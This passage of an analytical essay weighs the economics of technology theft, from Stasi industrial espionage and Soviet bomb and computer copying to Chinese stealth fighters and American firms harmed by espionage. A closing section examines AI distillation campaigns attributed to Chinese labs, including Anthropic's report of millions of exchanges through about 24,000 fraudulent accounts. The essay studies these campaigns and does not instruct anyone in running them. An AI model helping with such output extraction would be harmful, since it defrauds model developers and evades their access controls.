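The equation compares each industry with itself at other times, after allowing for changes that affected all industries in the same year. In the online appendix to the 2020 version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate ρ at −0.052, with a standard error of 0.012. One more stolen item per million euros of output therefore made West Germany's advantage about 5 per cent smaller three years later. The average industry received about 1.5 items per million euros in three years, so one more was a large increase.

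This comparison could still be misleading. When West German companies invent more, the gap widens and spies also find more to steal, which would hide some of the benefit of espionage. The Stasi might also have concentrated on industries that the government already expected to catch up.

To deal with these problems, Glitz and Meyersson used two instrumental variables, which are sources of variation in espionage that should be otherwise unrelated to productivity. The first uses what informants already reporting in 1970 covered that year to predict how much information each industry received. The Stasi could hardly have recruited these informants with later plans in mind. The second uses the loss of productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired, lost their jobs or risked exposure. If espionage helps, an industry that loses such informants should do worse.

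In the 2020 appendix, the first instrument gives an estimate of −0.072 and the second −0.120. Both imply a larger effect than the main estimate but are much less certain. With only 16 industries, ordinary standard errors can make a result look more precise than it is. Under a test designed for small numbers of groups, if espionage had no effect, an estimate this far from zero would turn up about 15 per cent of the time with either instrument, compared with about 1 per cent for the main estimate.

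In a placebo test in the 2017 version, Glitz and Meyersson replaced East Germany with each of 18 other developed countries, none of which had received the Stasi's material. The number of stolen items did not predict these countries' productivity gaps with West Germany, as it should have if it merely reflected how fast West German industry was advancing. The combined estimate was small and insignificant, and the only country with a result significant even at the 10 per cent level was Luxembourg, where the sign was the opposite of East Germany's. Espionage also had no measurable effect on West German productivity growth, as one would expect when a thief copies technology and hardly competes with the victim for customers.

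The estimated effect depends on how one measures espionage. Dividing the number of stolen items by output from three years earlier, or by output in 1970, still gives a statistically significant result in the 2020 appendix. Dividing it by the number of workers, or using the raw count, gives small estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Much of what the spies delivered was probably of little use. The Stasi graded about 40 per cent of the items and rated only 2.8 per cent of those "very valuable". In the 2017 version, these few items account for much of the benefit, while items of average value had no detectable effect. Items with low grades also seem to have helped a little, so the benefit did not rise steadily with the grade.

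Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War, according to the 2020 version. The 2017 simulation implies only about 6 per cent, although the main regression estimates in the two versions are almost the same. The total therefore depends heavily on the simulation's design. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a summary of the later version, puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's foreign intelligence service had a far smaller operating budget, which its last head put at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year at the end of the 1980s. That budget excludes the cost of the engineers and factories that turned stolen documents into products.

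### Industries close to the West

For the 2017 version, Glitz and Meyersson also sorted their observations into four groups by the size of the gap at the start of each three-year period. From the smallest gap to the largest, the estimated effect of one more stolen item per million euros was −0.388, −0.128, −0.065 and −0.032, and the last is not significant. The 2020 version likewise reports larger returns in industries closer to the frontier. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that East German researchers and engineers could use stolen knowledge better where they were already close to the West, which would make domestic ability and theft complements in use. Griffith, Redding and van Reenen found, by contrast, that ordinary research had larger returns in industries further from the frontier.

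However, being close to the frontier is not the same as having strong research. The 2020 appendix gives averages for each industry, including these six:

| Industry | West German TFP as a multiple of East German | Stolen items per million euros | East German patent applications per million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Coking and petroleum | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
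| Mining | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Food and tobacco | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Chemicals | 7.8 | 2.21 | 0.93 |
| Electronics | 8.3 | 5.34 | 1.68 |

The industries closest to the West did hardly any research, if patents are a fair guide. Electronics applied for about a hundred times as many patents, relative to its output, as food and tobacco. If research made stolen technology useful, electronics and chemicals should have gained a lot from each item. East German power stations and refineries may have gained more because they already worked much like Western ones, and their staff could see how a better process would fit in. This knowledge is also a form of absorptive capacity, but it comes from running plants rather than from laboratory work.

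The table also suggests an explanation unrelated to absorptive capacity. The industries closest to the West received few stolen items, and the first few may have been the most useful. An extra item per million euros was several times what these industries normally received in three years, so the estimate of −0.388 describes a far larger change than any they experienced. I would not conclude from the four estimates that a thief needs its own research, though they do suggest that it needs some relevant experience.

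### Espionage and East German research

The evidence that theft displaced research is stronger. In the 2020 appendix, one more stolen item per million euros of output was followed by 0.144 fewer East German patent applications per million euros, compared with an average of 0.31. The estimated fall is 0.236 with the instrument based on early informants and 0.620 with the one based on departing informants. The first two results are statistically significant under the stricter test, but the third is not.

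The informants' departures come closest to showing how research responds when theft becomes harder. When an informant retired, the industry lost a source of stolen technology for reasons that probably had little to do with its plans, and the estimate suggests that it then patented more. In the terms used earlier, theft and research were substitutes in spending. If Glitz and Meyersson's reading of the four groups is right, the two were also complements in use, as in the invented example where σ was 2.

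Glitz and Meyersson think that Western embargoes and a large supply of informants made espionage cheap compared with research. The Stasi apparently saw replacing research as a benefit. It estimated internally that espionage had saved East German industry about 75 million marks in research spending, according to a draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2016).

Patents are a poor measure of research in a planned economy, where a company could not expect to profit from them as it would in a market. They also miss imitative research. An engineer who spends a year working out how an IBM computer works has done research but has nothing new to patent. Part of the fall in patents may therefore reflect a shift from original to imitative research, with no drop in the total amount. In the 2017 version, patent applications correlate almost perfectly (0.976) with the number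 of university-trained research staff, which supports using patents as a measure. But the staff figures cover only 1986 to 1989, and large industries would have more staff and more applications anyway.

The embargo also limits how far the East German results apply to other countries. East Germany could buy few licences or advanced machines, so when theft became easier, it could mainly replace research. In a more open economy, theft might replace purchases rather than research. But the returns to espionage do not seem to have depended on the embargo, since the 2017 version finds them no larger in industries where East Germany imported especially little compared with the West.

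### How much home research could have made up

If espionage held back East German research, ending it would have led laboratories to do more of their own, offsetting part of the loss of stolen technology. Glitz and Meyersson simulated this in the 2017 version of their paper. Without espionage, the productivity gap with West Germany in 1989 would have been 0.083 log points wider if East German patenting had stayed the same, and 0.061 wider if patenting had risen as much as they estimate. The extra home research would therefore have made up 0.022 log points, or about a quarter of the loss.

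In the regression estimates, an industry's productivity grows by 0.027 log points less over three years for each item per million euros that it no longer receives. The industry also applies for 0.115 more patents per million euros. Each additional patent per million euros later adds 0.058 log points to productivity growth, so the extra patents recover 0.0067, or about a quarter of the loss. The 0.058 estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.044. Home research would have made up about three fifths of the loss if the true figure were at the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, and none of it if the true figure were zero.

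The same estimates help explain why the gap remained so wide after two decades of theft. In the model, an industry that gains on the West loses about half of that gain over the next three years, because industries closer to the frontier catch up more slowly. A steady 1.5 items per million euros therefore keeps an industry only about 0.08 log points ahead of where it would otherwise have been, however long the theft continues. Errors in the productivity data probably make the gains appear to fade faster than they did, but the pattern fits Meyersson's own description of espionage, in a *Science* news story excerpted by OODA Loop, as "a way to keep up" and not a way to become a world leader.

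### Electronics and the two verdicts

In the 1970s the East German leadership decided to make the country a world leader in computers. Its engineers had already taken apart and copied more than a dozen Western machines, including the IBM 360, a leading mainframe of the 1960s. By 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

Electronics received about two thirds of all the items that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry, but its TFP gap with West Germany still grew. In the 2017 version, the gap rose from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989, when West German TFP was a little over five times East German TFP. The gap is larger in the 2020 version, which treats capital differently. In the 2017 simulation, the 1989 gap would have been 562 per cent without espionage, or 603 per cent if home patenting had not responded. These two estimates assume that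 a stolen item helped as much in electronics as in the average industry. They may be too high, since stolen items seem to have helped less in industries that were far behind.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files for her book *Seduced by Secrets*, considers its technological espionage a failure. She argues that the Stasi's secrecy hindered science, which needs openness, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as the country put more and more resources into stealing technology. In the *Science* story, she credits the spies with early successes, including the IBM 360, but says that they stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, and she calls the computing effort "a fiasco". The 1-megabit chip required vastly more spying and more embargoed equipment than earlier projects, at a time when easy access to secrets had already discouraged investment in research.

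Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage reduced research but write that the programme "can by all means be viewed as a success". They compare East German industry with what it would have been without spies, while Macrakis compares its achievements in computing with the government's ambitions. Both verdicts can be right about electronics, where the gap widened but might have widened more without espionage.

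They differ more seriously over how much damage the neglect of research did. Glitz and Meyersson's simulation suggests the damage was small compared with the gains, but they estimated how research responded to espionage using changes over three-year periods. A country that had never relied on spies might have built up laboratories over decades, and the value of that experience would not show up in such estimates. Macrakis's account allows for this slow loss, but she cannot show how well East German computing would have done without espionage. It might have failed anyway because of the embargo and the weaknesses of central planning.

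East Germany may also have been unusually successful at industrial espionage. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), less advanced economies often have trouble fitting stolen technology into their industries, and what the Soviet Union stole during the Cold War often led to technical dead ends.

When Germany reunified in 1990, East German companies lost their informants and had to compete with Western companies with decades of research experience, and many did badly. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether the East German companies' dependence on espionage was partly to blame.

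## Stolen designs for bombs, computers and aircraft

Historians have studied several other states that stole or copied advanced technology, though no other country left records of its thefts as complete as the Stasi's. These states started with very different amounts of knowledge.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists before its spies learned anything about the bomb. In 1939 and 1940 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated what a chain reaction in uranium would require. Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without any outside cause. The German invasion of 1941 interrupted most of this work. Because he knew the field, Flerov noticed in 1942 that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and he concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.

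Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project from 1943, studied the spies' reports and wrote questions for the spies to answer. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

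The physicists had a lot of work to do in those four years. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin, worried that the Americans had planted false information and let only a few people see the stolen papers. Khariton's team repeated the calculations and experiments, and its leaders could compare the results with what Fuchs had supplied. The project also needed uranium, which was scarce. A Soviet team found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Kurchatov later said that the find had saved about a year.

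The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the theft saved two or three years, but it did not replace Soviet research. By 1949 Khariton's team had its own design, which weighed about half as much as the copy of the American bomb and was roughly twice as powerful. The government wanted to test the copy first because it knew the copy would work, so the team did not test its own design until 1951. Stalin gave the project almost anything it asked for, so paying for spies did not take money from physics, much as in the earlier example with a free budget.

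Libya had far less scientific expertise to build on. From 1997 it bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, and later drawings of a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Pakistan, which had many more scientists, could enrich uranium to weapons grade within about ten years of Khan's theft. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had produced no enriched uranium, and it told inspectors that it had nobody competent to assess the drawings. Its lack of scientists only partly explains this failure, because sanctions and wavering political interest also held it back.

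### The decision to copy the IBM 360

In December 1967 the Soviet government ordered its computer industry to develop a single family of compatible machines. By the end of 1969 it had agreed with five East European allies, including East Germany, to copy the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964.

Soviet engineers could design good computers themselves. The BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's institute developed in the mid-1960s, performed about a million operations a second. But Soviet factories made many models that could not run each other's programs, and software was scarce. A machine compatible with IBM's System/360 could run the many programs already written for it. Lebedev and several other designers opposed copying the 360, partly because a copy would always be years behind.

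IBM had published much of what engineers needed to know about how a 360 should behave, and the Soviet bloc obtained programs and some machines through intermediaries and spies. Its factories could not make IBM's circuits, so engineers had to design new ones that gave the same results. The first copies appeared in 1972, two years after IBM had announced the successor to the 360.

The Soviet Union then phased out its main civilian computer families, and many of their designers went to work on the copies. This resembles the shift from original to imitative research in Bae's model, although Lebedev's institute continued to develop its own machines, mainly for the military. The decision may have ended the Soviet Union's chance of a strong computer industry, as some of the designers believed. However, Soviet chip-making was also far behind, which would have held back original designs too.

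The Soviet military stole on a much larger scale. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) quotes a 1985 CIA assessment that over 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western documents and hardware. The CIA estimated that stolen technology could shorten a well-advanced project by up to two years and an early-stage project by up to five. The Soviet Union then moved the resources it had saved to other military research. If this is right, theft replaced research within a project without necessarily reducing the total amount of research. The figures come from a government that was pressing for tighter export controls.

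### Why weapons may have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that a rising power could copy its rivals' weapons fairly easily a century ago but no longer can, contrary to what many scholars of international relations assume.

Their argument starts with the growing complexity of combat aircraft, which had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of components that might interfere with each other grows much faster. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, which is about 45,000 for 300 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find and fix the ones that do.

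Copying a more complex weapon takes more knowledge and more specialised equipment. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year. By contrast, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can ruin a modern stealth aircraft's ability to avoid detection by radar. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. It later bought better machines illegally from a Japanese company, so a country that steals a design can sometimes buy the equipment its own industry lacks.

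The knowledge has also become harder to steal, according to Gilli and Gilli, because more of it is tacit. Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which design will be easy to manufacture. Around 2000 the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, but it had few records of the process, and most of the people who knew the process had left. It took about ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. The Los Alamos laboratory later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had noticed, and that modern cleaning methods removed it.

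Finally, this knowledge belongs to organisations more than to individuals. Over 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a single defector could pass on only a small part of what the group knew. Gilli and Gilli conclude that a state must build an industrial and research base comparable to the original maker's before it can copy such a weapon, and that copying will then save it little time or money.

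### Battleships and stealth fighters

To test this, Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

| | German battleships | Chinese stealth fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon to match | *Dreadnought*, 1906 | F-22, 2005 |
| Experience at the start | A little over ten years of building modern warships | Assembling foreign aircraft and building Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s |
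| Access to the rival's technology | Limited, and the navy ignored much of it | About 50 terabytes of stolen data, a crashed American stealth aircraft, and foreign engines and advisers |
| Result by Gilli and Gilli's account | Ships about as good as Britain's within three to five years | A fighter still inferior to the F-22 after about twenty years |

China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017 with engines that could not sustain supersonic flight as efficiently as the F-22's. China had spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on developing an engine for its combat aircraft, but the one intended for the J-20 had exploded in a ground test. Chinese engineers had similar trouble with the Su-27, an older Russian fighter they had first built under licence. Their engines for the unlicensed version reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the original.

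Gilli and Gilli estimate that copying made the J-20 only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than the F-22. The prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, which is still modest for a worse aircraft.

Germany's industrial strength complicates the comparison with China. Krupp made some of the best armour in the world, and Germany's chemical industry was ahead of Britain's, yet Gilli and Gilli class both countries as starting with little absorptive capacity in the relevant industry. The difference in industrial strength may explain why Germany caught up quickly and China slowly, even if copying had not become any harder over the century. Japan gives better evidence of a change over time. It went from buying British warships to building better ones in under a decade before the First World War. In the 1980s and 1990s, when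 it was a leader in high technology and had American help, it produced a fighter that was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

Gilli and Gilli also judge China by whether it matched the F-22. Whether the theft was worthwhile depends on how the J-20 compares with the fighter China would have built without the theft, and nobody knows how long that fighter would have taken to build.

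### Objections and replies

Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars Gilli and Gilli criticise, had earlier warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it relied more on commercial technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal. Horowitz's warning matters for AI because the chips and much of the software that run AI models are commercial products, whereas Gilli and Gilli's evidence comes mostly from equipment that no commercial company makes or needs.

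Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepts Gilli and Gilli's argument in the case of stealth aircraft but doubts that it applies to weapons in general. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he points out that many industrialised countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and that the others have often made a political decision not to. He also argues that the battleship *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth required new research. Precision-guided weapons would be a fairer modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered them more easily than stealth. He adds that Gilli and Gilli neglect export controls and the legal arms trade, in which a seller's cooperation may spread technology better than hacking does.

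Gilli and Gilli answer in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and used components that engineers had only just developed. The F-22, by contrast, improved on existing stealth and engine technology. They concede more on missiles. Their article calls some of them comparatively cheap and unsophisticated. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli says only that China would not be buying aircraft carriers and fighters if it thought missiles were enough.

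In the second part of their reply, they argue that although China was already second only to the United States in stealth, second place may be worth little when small defects let an enemy's radar find the aircraft. This is a good reason to doubt that a fighter that looks like an F-22 in photographs performs like one. The argument is less relevant to technology that is still useful when it is slightly worse, as an AI model is for most purposes.

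### China's aircraft since 2019

Some of the evidence from 2019 is now out of date. China began fitting its own engines to production J-20s around 2021, and by 2024 it had built more J-20s than the United States ever built F-22s. Two new tailless designs first appeared in public in December 2024, and many analysts regard them as the next generation of combat aircraft. In 2025 China showed a second type of stealth fighter taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. A new version of the J-15 used the same catapults, whereas earlier J-15s could take off from older carriers only with a light load.

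China has moved beyond building inferior copies, although outsiders still cannot measure how well these aircraft evade radar or how reliable their engines are. Gilli and Gilli argued only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply, and its progress took more than two decades and enormous spending. But they underestimated how soon China's accumulated experience would begin to produce results.

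Stolen designs may also leave a thief with the wrong idea of why a weapon works. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a June 2026 US Air Force analysis, which found that China attributes American success with stealth mainly to advanced technology. According to the analysis, the Americans succeeded because they used stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. Air forces learn how to do this by operating aircraft, though the US Air Force has an interest in thinking that such knowledge matters.

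### Research as part of acquisition

China's government uses foreign technology alongside domestic research, not as a replacement for it. *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung, 2014) describes an official four-step policy: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate. China obtains a technology by purchase, cooperation or theft, studies it, combines it with domestic technology, and produces a modified version. Cheung matches each step to a part of absorptive capacity.

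Research organisations take part from the beginning, because they tell the collectors what to look for. In 2006 China had around 400 centres, with about 50,000 staff, that analysed foreign scientific and technical information, most of it from open sources. Engineering centres and laboratories then try to turn the information into working equipment. Cheung saw this last step as a major bottleneck, because China could not manufacture precisely enough.

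Yet Cheung also writes that research plays a limited role, or none, in a defence industry based on imitation. Most of the work he describes is engineering, testing and document analysis. China therefore needed a large technical organisation to use foreign technology, but his account does not show that it needed much original science.

His account gives some support to the idea that people carry tacit knowledge with them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, China gained access to its weapons factories and engineers, and Cheung thinks this may have moved parts of the Chinese defence industry forward by a generation or more. But even a willing seller may not be enough to get a technology into production quickly. China bought a licence to make a Rolls-Royce jet engine, the Spey, in 1975, but did not produce it regularly until the early 2000s. Cheung and colleagues call the acquisition "painstaking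 and at times baffling". Part of the delay came from shifting priorities and a shortage of aircraft to put the engine in.

*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from the American research organisation MITRE, attributes most of the Chinese military's capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology, although it notes that advanced technologies remained difficult to copy. China's spending on research and development rose from about 0.6 per cent of GDP in the mid-1990s to about 2.7 per cent in 2024. Economic growth and government policy could explain this rise without espionage, but theft on a very large scale has evidently not stopped China from expanding its own research.

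### What happens to the victims

Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets, most of them technological, from American firms. In 126 cases the thief delivered the information to someone who could use it, and 129 of the attempts involved China. Kao and Tadepalli compared each targeted firm with others in its industry. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

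To test whether these firms would have declined anyway, Kao and Tadepalli looked at the 38 failed attempts, in which no information reached a beneficiary, and found no decline at the targeted firms. The difference between successful and failed thefts is statistically clear for revenue but not for research spending, which fell more slowly and varied more. Firms with poor security might also be badly run in other ways, which would make both successful theft and later decline more likely.

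The harm was greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that these industries depend on a few established technologies, while in faster-moving industries a stolen technology would soon have been obsolete anyway. AI would be one of the faster-moving industries. Glitz and Meyersson found no such harm in West Germany.

American exports in the targeted industries fell by 40 per cent over ten years, but China's share of the world market did not rise. Kao and Tadepalli call the finding about China less certain. Chinese exports also rose in industries where the theft had failed, so they were probably growing for other reasons, and it is hard to say what would have happened without espionage. About a third of the product categories in the failed cases also appear among the successful ones, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Taken literally,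 the estimates imply that successful theft reduced Chinese exports, which is hard to explain.

Measuring exports would also leave out some of the benefit, because a Chinese company might use a stolen method to replace imports and sell only at home, and a military beneficiary might sell nothing. Kao and Tadepalli could link only 27 cases to a publicly traded company suspected of benefiting, too few to measure what the thieves gained or whether they cut their own research. The study covers only thefts that somebody discovered and made public.

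### How software compares

Gilli and Gilli consider software the hardest part of a modern fighter. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, published in War on the Rocks, they write that even 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code cause problems that take a long time to fix. At that rate, the F-35's 5.6 million lines would contain about 33,000 defects. But these difficulties come from writing software for a new aircraft. A thief who copied the F-35's finished software would get every correction its engineers had made, and the only obstacle to using it would be the lack of an F-35 to run it on.

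Model weights differ from these designs because the hardware they need is on sale, at least to states that can get around export controls. Soviet engineers needed years to build a machine that could run IBM's programs, but a thief of weights who has suitable chips can skip that stage. Copies of the weights are also exact, whereas a copied turbine blade may contain an impurity that nobody notices until the engine fails. Engineers can test a stolen model within minutes of loading it, and if it gives bad answers, they can change the settings and try again.

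Training a new model is more like building a jet engine. It takes a large team whose experience is only partly written down, and a recipe may depend on a quirk of the data that nobody thought to record, like the impurity in Fogbank. Still, AI researchers can test many ideas on small models in hours or days, while a new jet engine needs years of tests. A state with enough chips could therefore gain the missing experience faster than China's engine makers did. Some of the most valuable secrets are also short enough for one person to remember, which makes a defecting AI researcher more useful than a defecting aircraft engineer.

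## Distillation and open-weight models as tests of the theory

AI capability already passes between countries on a large scale in two ways that outsiders can partly observe. Chinese companies distill American models by training their own models on the outputs, and developers in several countries publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Both give followers something they would otherwise have had to develop themselves.

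If such transfers replace research, a weak laboratory should gain about as much from them as a strong one, and the companies that use them most should do less research of their own. If absorptive capacity matters, the strong laboratory should gain more. Its research spending could still rise or fall, as the earlier examples with a fixed budget showed, so gains and spending need separate evidence.

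### The accusations and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development. But the amount the companies extracted doesn't establish how much it helped them.

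Anthropic had given more precise figures in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them with high confidence to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it also has records that nobody else can see. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

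The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended the practice. In July its Ministry of Commerce credited the companies' success to years of basic research and pointed out how soon some Chinese models had followed American ones (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)). Its September reply to the advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calls distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

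The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that major AI companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

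### Models that did not exist yet

DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, in January 2025. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train these two. Most of the twelve came out after those first releases. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, for example, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

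The agencies may have later versions in mind. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and it kept the V3 name for V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. GPT-5's outputs could therefore have gone into V3.2, but not into R1, which was last updated in May. But the agencies date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available. Perhaps they gave the wrong period, or listed every model that DeepSeek queried without checking which ones contributed to which product.

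The first versions of V3 and R1 made DeepSeek famous, and only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one smaller model on the list could have helped train them. DeepSeek told referees for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). But it conceded that the web pages used to train V3 might have contained some outputs of other companies' models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

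The advisory has a similar difficulty with its claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied to an earlier version of this charge that Fable had gone public on 1 July 2026 and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a company could collect useful data in two weeks and might add some of it at the end of training, but it could hardly build the core of a model that way.

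### What the outputs were worth

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates the amount of data by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his assumption to Anthropic's figures for each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
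| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning; grading answers; politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents; coding; computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding by agents; tool use |

Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve Moonshot's and MiniMax's post-training, which is the training that follows a model's initial training on a vast amount of text. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of such data. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He may be slightly underrating it, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distil DeepSeek's R1 at around 4 billion tokens. In his favour, DeepSeek spread its queries over several tasks, and grading an answer usually takes far fewer tokens than writing one.

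A developer still has work to do after collecting another model's outputs. Training on them makes some models worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, and Interconnects calls this "fundamentally a research problem". Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, adds that the most capable model is often not the best teacher. He expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field that is new to it, such as advanced physics. After that, the laboratory has to generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning.

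Reinforcement learning limits what distillation can do, because a model learns best from its own attempts at a problem. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that outputs from American models mainly give this process a good starting point, and that losing them would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories, which could pay human experts for examples instead, as American companies do. Beren's employer, Zyphra, also distils other developers' models, but DeepSeek's published work supports the argument. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked solutions, and its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70.

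The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, by contrast, calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. It cites Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe efforts to capture the reasoning of leading models. These papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers consider distillation worth pursuing. They are also evidence that distillation takes research, but they cannot show how much of any commercial model's ability came from it.

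Epoch AI comes closest to an overall estimate, though it treats its figure as a weak guess. It suggests that a laboratory that distils might reach a broad set of capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At the growth rates used earlier, a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute would stay about ten months behind. If distillation made its compute go three times as far, the lag would shrink to about five months. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. On these rough numbers, distillation saves a laboratory months, and losing it would cause a one-time delay rather than a gap that grows every year.

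Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill?*, written from an investor's point of view, likewise predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. In this case the stronger companies would gain less from distillation, probably because the outputs duplicate data they already have.

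### Strong and weak students

Distillation experiments can directly measure how the benefit depends on the recipient. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights that had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first, but they imitated ChatGPT's style far better than its factual accuracy. On tasks that the training examples did not cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The paper concluded that an imitator needed either an unwieldy amount of data or a better model to start with.

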